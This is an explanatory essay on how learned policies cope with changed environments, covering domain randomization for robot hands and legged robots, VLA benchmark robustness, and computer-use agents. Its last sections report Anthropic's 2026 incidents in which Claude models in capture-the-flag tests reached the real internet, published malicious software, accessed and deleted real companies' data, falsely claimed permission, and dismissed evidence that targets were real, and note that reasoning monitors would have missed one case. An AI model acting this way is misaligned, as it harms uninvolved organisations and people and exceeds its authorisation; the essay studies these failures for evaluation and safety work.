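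A single simulator can do almost as well if its settings are near the middle. With motors of average strength (b = 1), training gives k = 1.2, which scores 1.56 with both the weak and the strong motors. Worst-case training would give the same k. Randomization improves the average by only 0.07 over this policy. But if the single simulator has weak motors and the real ones are strong, the robot falls. How much randomization helps therefore depends on how wrong the simulator would otherwise be.

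### What a robot hand needed

OpenAI's work on robot hands gives the clearest evidence for randomization. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), a policy trained in simulation turned a block in a real robot hand to one requested orientation after another. Each trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one orientation without reaching it, or had reached 50 orientations.

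Training varied the physics, for instance masses by up to 50% and friction by up to 30%. It also added noise to the readings, and a group of effects that the basic simulator lacked. These included slack in the motors, late and noisy commands, tracking markers that froze for a moment, and small random forces on the block. The researchers then trained new policies with one group left out and ran each policy ten times on the hand:

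| Left out of training | Median successes | Mean successes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 18.8 |
| Noise in the readings | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| Varied physics | 2 | 3.5 |
| Added effects | 2 | 3.5 |
| All of these | 0 | 1.1 |

Leaving out either the varied physics or the added effects took away most of the hand's performance, so the success can't be divided between them.

The effect of adding noise to the simulated readings is less certain. The complete policy's ten trials ranged from 1 to 50 successes, so the drop in the median from 13 to 8.5 without the added noise could easily be chance. The motion-capture system that tracked the block also had very little noise. When the block was tracked by cameras, which gave poorer readings, leaving out the added noise cut the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

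Randomization made training much slower. A policy needed about 3 years of simulated experience to learn to turn the block without randomization, and about 100 years to reach the same level with everything randomized. Computing time rose from one and a half hours to 50. Randomization also didn't completely close the gap between simulation and the real robot, since the policy that managed a median of 13 on the real hand managed 50 in simulation.

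Visual randomization can make an even larger difference. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI's researchers trained a network on computer-generated images to estimate a cube's position and orientation from three cameras. They varied the lighting, camera positions, colours, materials and background. The network's average orientation error was 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images. A network trained without these variations had an average error of 4.0 degrees in simulation but 128.8 degrees on real images, which is no better than random guessing, where the average error would be about 126 degrees.

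### Widening the ranges automatically

An engineer who sets the ranges by hand has to guess how wide they should be, and guess again when the hardware changes. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* introduced automatic domain randomization to avoid this, widening the ranges only as the policy becomes able to handle them. Training starts in a single simulator with measured settings. The computer regularly fixes one setting at the edge of its current range, draws the others at random and records how many successes the policy achieves. After 240 such episodes, it averages the results. If the average is at least 20 successes per episode, that edge moves outwards by a small step. If it is 10 or fewer, the edge moves back.

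The researchers compared this method with hand-set ranges on the block task:

| Ranges in training | Mean successes in simulation | Mean successes on the hand | Median on the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand, 14 days | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Automatic, 4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Automatic, 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Automatic, much longer and larger training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

An engineer choosing between the two 14-day policies by their simulation scores would have picked the one that failed on the robot hand. The simulated test used roughly the manually set ranges, so it measured performance in conditions the engineer had already thought of. The automatic ranges were at least 1.6 times as wide, judging by the entropy figures for the two distributions in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. The policy in the last row had even wider ranges but also far more training, so its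 result doesn't isolate the effect of the wider ranges.

The researchers also put their 2018 policy back on the hand, and its mean fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0. The policy was frozen and the task was the same, but the team had since rebuilt parts of the physical set-up, without intending to make the task harder. Changes of that size evidently fell outside the manually set randomization ranges, or at least outside what the policy had learned to handle.

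Simulator accuracy still mattered even with wide randomization ranges. After the team improved its model of how the finger joints move together and adjusted it to match recordings of the real hand, the average number of face turns per trial on a simplified cube rose from 4.8 to 14.3. On the full cube, the best policy completed a difficult sequence of 43 moves in two of ten trials. When it also had to read the cube's face angles from the cameras instead of sensors inside the cube, it never completed the sequence.

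### Working out the physics during the task

The policy in the tilt loop had to compromise because it responded to each tilt the same way, regardless of what came before. A policy with memory can find out which motors it has. If it commands a correction of u degrees, weak motors deliver half of that and strong ones one and a half times as much, so the next tilt differs by u degrees between the two cases. With random pushes of one degree, each step provides u²/2 nats of evidence. At the compromise setting of k = 1.09, this averages between 0.7 and 1.0 nats per step, so the ideal test with a 1% error limit would need roughly four to six steps to identify the motors. The policy could then switch to the best k for them and reduce the squared tilt to 1.00.

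Randomization trains a policy without memory to use one behaviour that is a compromise across the varied environments, while a policy with memory can learn to identify which environment it is in and adapt, even though its parameters stay frozen.

The policy that controlled OpenAI's robot hand in 2018 appears to have used its memory to adapt to the conditions it was in. It had a median of 13 successes on the real hand, against 3.5 and 3 for two versions without memory. Without randomization, policies with and without memory learned the simulated task equally well, so memory was useful mainly because the conditions varied. After the policy had handled a block for five seconds, whether the block was larger or smaller than average could be predicted from the policy's memory in 80% of cases.

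*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* tested the adaptation in 10,000 simulated trials, each with up to 50 flips of the cube. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which took about four seconds. Later flips were faster partly because the cube had settled into a better position. But when the researchers erased the policy's memory after the tenth flip, with the cube still in a good position, the next flips took longer again. When they changed the physics instead, the policy also failed more often, probably because it kept acting on what it had learned about the old physics.

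The researchers also disabled a random joint partway through. The failure rate jumped and then fell as the policy adjusted, but the policy never did quite as well as when the joint was broken from the start. The researchers suspect that some of the information in its memory had become hard to revise. A policy that infers its conditions can therefore handle a change less well when it happens during operation than when it happens beforehand.

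Giving a robot information about the conditions it faces can help more than training it under those conditions. For example, the two-legged robot Cassie gained far more from an estimate of each joint's health than from training with weakened joints alone.

A policy needs movement to infer how a robot's motors behave, so it learns nothing about them while the robot stands perfectly upright and needs no corrections. OpenAI's researchers noticed something similar on the real hand. The policy seemed more likely to drop the cube after struggling with one face for a while, and they suggest that it had by then lost its information about how the whole cube moves.

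### A quadruped that walked without randomization

Not everyone found randomization necessary. Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, trained a four-legged robot called Laikago to trot and to pace (move both legs on one side together). They used policies without memory and trained them in a single simulator with fixed physics. The policies worked on the real robot without further adaptation, which an earlier team had needed on the same model of robot.

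Xie and colleagues traced the difference to two design choices. They gave the policy an estimate of how fast the body was moving, where the earlier team had used only raw sensor readings. They also used a soft motor setting, or gain, so that a joint pushed only gently towards its target angle. To test these choices, they removed the velocity estimate from the pacing policy and made the trotting policy's motors four times as stiff. They trained each version with and without randomized mass, inertia, motor gain and delay. The table gives the largest disturbance that the robot survived for ten seconds in simulation, averaged over three training runs, and the outcome on the real robot:

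| Policy | Added mass (kg) | Delay (ms) | Sideways push (N) | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | 20 | 17 | 43 | works |
| Pace, no velocity estimate | 18 | 12 | 22 | fails |
| Same, randomized | 9 | 38 | 13 | fails |
| Trot | 9 | 17 | 50 | works |
| Trot, stiff motors | 18 | 17 | 18 | fails |
| Same, randomized | 8 | 41 | 12 | fails |

Randomization didn't fix either design. Without the velocity estimate, the pacing robot couldn't control its sideways speed and often fell over, even after training with sideways pushes. If a robot at rest and a robot drifting left produce the same readings, a policy without memory has to treat them alike, however varied its training. When one of the stiff robot's feet reached the ground later than expected, the robot kept driving the leg to its planned position and sometimes kicked backwards.

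Randomization did not reliably make the policies more robust either. It greatly increased the delay they could tolerate, but the pacing robot tolerated only half as much added mass as it did without randomization, even though mass was one of the randomized properties. The extra tolerance for delay did not help on the real robot, whose delay was under 4 milliseconds. Randomization also reduced the well-designed trotting policy's top speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second. *Sim-to-Real* had reported a similar drawback on Minitaur, where randomized training made returns steadier but lower on average.

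Xie and colleagues conclude that dynamics randomization can be neither necessary nor sufficient, and recommend randomizing only properties that matter. They applied this advice by training a policy with random delays of up to 20 milliseconds and randomizing nothing else. The policy coped with delays of 32 milliseconds, up from 17, both in simulation and on the robot.

Xie and colleagues' evidence is strong for this robot and these gaits, but it doesn't contradict OpenAI's results. Laikago's maker had measured its body mass to within about 5%, and its delay was short, so the single simulator was already close to the real robot. The policy also received the information it needed. OpenAI's simulator had rigid contacts and simplified tendons, and its policy had to handle an object that kept touching and leaving the robot's fingers. Randomization therefore had more to cover, and the policy had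 a memory that let it make use of the randomization. Xie and colleagues expect more trouble with faster movements such as running and jumping, and they measured only one policy for each gait on the real robot. The real pacing robot carried 8 kilograms, compared with 20 in simulation, so the simulated limits were unreliable even though the policy transferred successfully.

The hardware results from 2026 described earlier mostly fit the advice to match the randomization to the robot. Varying friction in training seemed to help on wet vinyl, and adding drifting position errors seemed to help Shehata's dancing humanoid. But matching the disturbance isn't always enough, since training a simulated hand on its own joint faults hardly helped.

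### Noise in the rules of Pac-Man

Randomization can also fail because it makes the task harder to learn. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) studied this in 60 versions of small grid games based on Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. They added small random numbers to the probability of every transition in a game, so that moves the original rules forbid could occasionally happen. They drew new numbers before each game, so training with this noise is a simple form of domain randomization. They trained one agent with the noise and one without it, and tested both with the noise.

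In several versions, the agent trained without noise scored higher in noisy tests than the agent trained with it. This held at both noise levels they tried and with two learning algorithms. In a more natural change to Pac-Man, where the ghosts could teleport, agents trained against ordinary ghosts also did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ones. In at least one Pac-Man layout, however, the agent trained without noise did worse.

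No policy can outscore the best policy for the noisy game, so if an agent trained without noise scores higher there than one trained with it, the agent trained with noise hasn't found the best policy. Each agent trained for only 1,000 games, and the noise may have slowed learning or steered the agent toward a worse policy. Bono and colleagues found that agents trained without noise tended to do as well or better when both agents had tried much the same actions in the same situations. Training with noise was usually better when the noise led to situations that the other agent had never explored.

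The main experiments used simple agents that store a separate value for each situation and action, so the results may not carry over to robots with neural networks. But two findings from neural networks are consistent with them. Glossop and colleagues' pole-balancing agents almost always did best when trained without noise, even in noisy tests. When OpenAI's researchers trained with wide ranges from the start instead of widening them gradually, the hand learned more slowly, and wider ranges slowed it further. An engineer who wants a robust policy may therefore do better to begin in a simulator with little or no noise and add variation later.

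### Changes that randomization leaves untouched

Domain randomization can vary only what the simulator models. In the 2018 experiments, the block sometimes caught in a screw hole in the real hand, and the simulated hand had no screw holes. The researchers also tried a ball but got only a few turns in a row, perhaps because they hadn't varied any of the simulator's settings for rolling.

In later work, the researchers added disturbances that don't correspond to any particular physical cause. A second network, whose random weights were redrawn for each episode, altered the policy's commands and pushed the cube. In transfer between simulators, this worked better than an adversary trained to do damage, and the researchers think variety helps more than a strong opponent. Stanton and colleagues trained an adversary because designers can't list every change in advance, but it made only three of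 their five simulated robots clearly more robust. Random pushes can imitate many faults in motors and contacts, but they can't supply a missing velocity reading or, as Minitaur's failures show, replace a correct motor model.

Domain randomization also can't prepare an agent for changes in what its owner wants if every simulator uses the same reward. Nor does it remove a misleading cue that every simulator contains. If the CoinRun levels had varied in gravity and monster speed but always had the coin by the end wall, an agent that just went right would still have earned the full reward in every level. A designer would think of moving the coin only after suspecting this problem.

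Randomization can also make a change harder to detect. Suppose an engineer trains a monitor on data from both tilt-loop simulators, so that weak and strong motors both count as normal. If the real robot's strong motors later lose two thirds of their strength, the average squared tilt under the compromise policy rises from 1.23 to 1.75, but the new data still match one of the simulators, so the monitor would classify them as normal. The loss is much easier to detect if the monitor compares the new data with how this robot moved when its motors were strong. The ideal test would then detect it in about five steps.

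## Robot foundation models and language-model agents in changed environments

Most of the policies discussed so far were small networks trained on a single task. Many newer robots, including the arm with the impaired joint, instead run vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are trained on large collections of images and text and then on recorded robot movements. These models mostly cope better with new lighting and backgrounds, as expected from training that is far more varied than a single simulator provides. But most fail when someone moves the objects or asks for a different task, often by smoothly carrying out a movement they learned in training.

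### Two harder versions of a standard test

Developers usually test VLA models on LIBERO, in which a simulated robot arm performs 40 household tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer. The models learn from 50 human demonstrations of each task. The test scenes are almost identical to those in the demonstrations, so a model can score well by repeating memorized movements.

Two benchmarks change the scenes more. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies seven things one at a time, from the camera's position to the wording of the instruction. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) rewords the instruction, restyles the objects, moves them, or asks for a different task in the same scene. The models are trained on the original LIBERO demonstrations but not on the altered scenes.

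Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CogACT2*, list results for 14 recent models on LIBERO-Plus and 12 on LIBERO-PRO, including their own model, CogACT2, which succeeds in 99.4% of attempts at the original tasks. These are success rates in percent, and every model counts equally in the averages:

| Change | Benchmark | Average | Lowest | CogACT2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | LIBERO-Plus | 96.5 | 94.3 | 99.6 |
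| Background | LIBERO-Plus | 91.7 | 57.7 | 99.4 |
| Wording of the instruction | LIBERO-Plus | 87.4 | 80.8 | 95.5 |
| Image noise | LIBERO-Plus | 85.7 | 39.8 | 95.9 |
| Layout | LIBERO-Plus | 84.1 | 77.5 | 90.2 |
| Camera | LIBERO-Plus | 74.6 | 33.8 | 91.1 |
| Arm's starting pose | LIBERO-Plus | 72.0 | 50.3 | 93.0 |
| Wording of the instruction | LIBERO-PRO | 95.4 | 80.3 | 98.9 |
| Look of the objects | LIBERO-PRO | 81.3 | 71.5 | 87.7 |
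| Task | LIBERO-PRO | 18.2 | 5.0 | 33.5 |
| Positions of the objects | LIBERO-PRO | 10.6 | 0.2 | 32.7 |

Changes to the camera and the starting pose already did the most harm in Fei and colleagues' 2025 tests, but the losses were much larger then. The success rate of the model π0 fell from 94.2% to 15.8% with a changed camera and to 6.6% with a changed starting pose. Its successor, π0.5, reaches 78.4% and 73.6% under these changes.

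CogACT2's training may explain part of its lead. Some of its training examples are made from still images, with a randomly chosen camera position and arm pose. This domain randomization covers the two properties whose changes hurt performance most in LIBERO-Plus. A second camera on the arm's wrist also helps. OpenVLA-OFT, another VLA model, succeeded in 59.7% of Fei and colleagues' tests with a changed main camera, while a version without the wrist camera succeeded in 16.8%.

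Weak points differ between models. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% for its model with new starting poses but only 58.4% with new layouts. *RoboSeed* (2026) warns that the kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus differ in difficulty, which is another instance of the problem of units.

Varied training still helps at this scale. On another benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0, CogACT2 lifted a pot in every ordinary scene but in only 43% of scenes with random clutter, textures, lighting and table heights. After training that included such scenes, it succeeded in all of them.

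### Moved objects and new tasks

CogACT2 succeeds in 90.2% of LIBERO-Plus's altered layouts but only 32.7% of LIBERO-PRO's altered positions. Some of the LIBERO-Plus layouts only add objects, and Fei and colleagues found that adding objects hurts several models' performance a little, while moving the target hurts it a lot. LIBERO-PRO swaps the positions of objects, so a robot that repeats a memorized movement reaches the wrong object.

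Zhou and colleagues' observations support this explanation. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for where the bottle usually stood and grasped at the air. Lee and Har show π0.5 picking up a bowl correctly, then setting it down where the plate used to be. Such failures can also be hard to predict. In one set of tasks with moved objects, π0.5 succeeded 21% of the time, and the best of five failure detectors had an AUROC of only 0.640.

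The high scores for reworded instructions don't establish that a model understands language, because a model that ignores the instruction would get them too. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, and its success rate hardly changed on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction with random letters, and the arm made almost the same movements as before.

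When Fei and colleagues changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, the models' success rate dropped nearly to zero, and they tended to fetch the original object. As in goal misgeneralization, the models kept the skill but pursued the wrong goal. Testing them only on the original task would not reveal this failure.

Published success rates for π0.5 on new tasks vary. Liang and colleagues report 25.3%, but *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.75%, taken from Zhou and colleagues' results. Both are far below the model's 97% on the original tasks. The model in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) also does far worse when the environment changes, succeeding in 98.4% of the original tasks, 8.8% with moved objects and 5.0% with new tasks.

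### Faults in the readings, the commands and the physics

LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO leave out most of the faults that ruined small policies, such as delay. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested seven VLA models with 22 kinds of change at three strengths each. They report the share of its normal success rate that a model keeps. These are averages over the seven models and the three strengths:

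| Change | Success kept |
|---|---|
| One to five extra objects | 78% |
| 5 to 20% of commands dropped | 70% |
| Mass and friction of objects, at most halved or doubled | 70% |
| One to three irrelevant clauses in the instruction | 49% |
| Commands one to five steps late | 48% |
| Motion blur | 46% |
| Noise in the measured position and angle of the gripper | 39% |
| 10 to 40% of the image covered | 33% |

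Much as with small policies, wrong readings and late commands do more damage than moderate changes in the physics. Late commands harmed all seven models more than dropped commands did. When commands arrived five steps late, the models kept only 16 to 45% of their normal success. This ranking could change if the disturbances were tested at different strengths.

The absolute losses look too large. One model, TBD-VLA, kept about 68% of its success at every strength of motion blur, so the amount of blur can't explain most of its loss. π0.5 kept 77% of its normal success when the brightness changed, but it succeeded in 96.2% of the lighting tests in LIBERO-Plus. Something unrelated to the particular change may have lowered success in all the altered runs. The comparison between kinds of change is probably more reliable than the size of any single loss.

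The averages also don't show near-total failures by individual models. With irrelevant clauses added to its instructions, OpenVLA-OFT kept only 0.4% of its normal success rate, while several other models kept more than 60% of theirs. The same type of model could do some tasks with no instruction at all. Its actions evidently do depend on the text, but they don't reliably follow its meaning.

### A model that reasons before each movement

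Tang and colleagues instead used Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model that also accepts images, as the policy. They trained it in simulation by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations, giving it a reward of 1 for each completed task. At every step, the model receives the camera images and writes out its reasoning, followed by the gripper's next pose. A separate controller moves the joints.

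On the original LIBERO tasks it succeeds in only 74.4% of attempts. But it still succeeds in 57.4% with a new task and 57.5% with moved objects, much more often than any model in the LIBERO-PRO results above. Its advantage doesn't extend to changes in appearance. On LIBERO-Plus it lost 12.2 percentage points, about as many as π0.5.

Tang and colleagues suggest that reasoning explains the difference, because the model works out what the instruction requires instead of repeating a demonstrated movement. When they set it to reason less, its success rate on the original tasks fell to 21.9%. The comparison with π0.5 doesn't isolate reasoning, though, since the two models also differ in size and training. The model also needs about 4.3 seconds of reasoning for each movement, even on very fast hardware, which is too long for a robot that has to catch its balance.

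The model also completed 18 of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot that it had never controlled, compared with none for the untrained version. The controller handled the robot's motors, which had caused so much trouble for the walking robots, so the model didn't have to learn them.

### The same changes in software

Tang and colleagues modelled their robot agent on computer-use agents, which look at a screenshot, reason and respond with a click or a keystroke. Changes can enter that loop at the same places. Suppose an agent orders supplies for an office from a shop's website:

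| Kind of change | Example | First sign in the agent's log |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The page now shows prices without tax | None |
| Action | The tool for placing orders has a new name | An error at the first order |
| Dynamics | The order button now charges the card at once | A missing confirmation page, after the first charge |
| Starting situation | The basket already contains someone else's items | Extra items in the list |
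| Reward | The office now wants recycled paper | None |

Software reports an error when a change makes an agent's input fail a check, as when a tool has been renamed. It doesn't report an error when the input is still valid but now means something else. Suppose an online shop starts reading dates with the month first. An agent that types 3/4 for a delivery on 3 April gets one on 4 March, and every step appears to succeed. If it types 25/4, the site rejects the date. The error appears only when the day is above 12, so a test with a single date could miss the change.

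A new page layout can make an agent fail in the same two ways. If the agent has memorized where the order button was, it may click on an empty part of the page, and nothing happens. If another button is there now, the agent presses that one, much as a VLA model grasps whatever object is in the old place.

A language-model agent may continue even after an obvious error, because it can look for another way to finish its task. This happened in two of the incidents that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed in 2026.

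### Tests that reached the real internet

Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on July 30, 2026. That September, it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident and examined why the models had continued.

All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a piece of secret data called the flag. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems belonged to the exercise.

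- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository and gained access to a security company's live database.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down. It searched for a replacement and gained access to unrelated organizations' systems.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It downloaded user records and deleted an account.
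- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the exercise, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times over the run, and also gained access to an outside system and read one person's information.

In the last case, the lack of a working way to quit contributed to the harm. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a command for giving up and a promise of no penalty for using it. In every replay, the model abandoned the task within four turns of finding its target gone.

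### Why the score would show no loss

Suppose a model gets 1 point for finding the flag and 0 otherwise. By the simulation lemma, a change lowers the expected return only if it lowers the points for some action or makes the flag harder to reach. The open internet connection did neither. In two incidents the target was already unreachable, and Opus 4.7 had taken about 1,800 actions on its target without finding the flag. These runs were on track to score zero with or without internet access. If an outside system had led a model to the flag, the model's score would have risen.

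The harm appears only if someone counts it separately, for example by deducting a point for every outside system that the model damages. In a sealed simulation the deduction is always zero, because there are no outside systems to damage. With the connection open, the same command can cause a real company to lose its data. The open connection changes the dynamics, since commands now reach other machines, but the serious change is in what those commands are worth to other people, whom the exercise's score doesn't include.

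### Evidence that the models explained away

The models had plenty of evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from its run, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be real. During the run itself, the model had clearly described new evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. After 72% it treated the output as part of the simulation, and otherwise it didn't address the question. (The 79% is a hit rate. To judge detectability, one would also need the rate of false alarms on output from a true simulation.)

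The research model wrote about 50,000 tokens investigating whether the internet was real, and concluded that the model itself was inside a complete replica. It had interpreted 31% of the evidence from that period as signs of a real system, while a separate copy of the model interpreted 66% of it that way.

Asking Mythos 5 during the run whether its actions might affect real systems would have helped only early on. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked this question. Soon after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged in most answers that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published the software, about 1,300 actions later, it almost never did.

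Recognizing the evidence and acting on it were also separate. Anthropic edited the transcripts just before harmful steps and let the models continue. For Opus 4.7, the last column counts any contact with the real company's system, including reading public pages:

| Model | What Anthropic added | Continued against the target |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs of a real internet | about 45% |
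| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was on the public internet | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

The stronger signs raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead just as often. Even after the explicit line, it looked for a simulated way to publish the software in 22% of replays.

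Opus 4.7, by contrast, already described the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. In follow-up questions it claimed to have permission 75% of the time, but when Anthropic asked who had given it, the model always answered that nobody had. A detector that identifies real systems would therefore not have changed its behaviour, but a clear statement about permission did.

Whether a computer is real makes no difference to finding the flag. Five times, Mythos 5 responded to signs of the real internet by noting that its next step would work either way, though never at a harmful step.

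Reminders lost much of their effect within a few turns. When Anthropic inserted a message limiting the task to the named systems, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the message came right before its next action, but in only 40% if three of its own turns came in between.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models wrote that they were in a simulation. It now attributes them partly to biased reasoning and recklessness. Without the open connection, there would have been no outside victims. The false statement in the prompt explains why the models began with the wrong belief, but not why Mythos 5 continued just as often after writing that the target might be real, or why Opus 4.7 attacked a company it had identified as real.

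### What a monitor could have seen

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can make the same mistake as the model. Anthropic found that its new monitors of this kind would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. In Anthropic's tests, its live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch such behaviour.

Network addresses are harder to dismiss. Anthropic's first search used AI agents to review about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident. A later search first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that remained and found all four incidents and no others as severe. The operators could have found the fault before the exercise began by trying to open an outside website from the test machine.

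It is harder to test whether newer models would behave better. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In the simulated replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly this time, that their environment was simulated. The test therefore has its own sim-to-real gap, and Anthropic is cautious about what it implies for the real internet.
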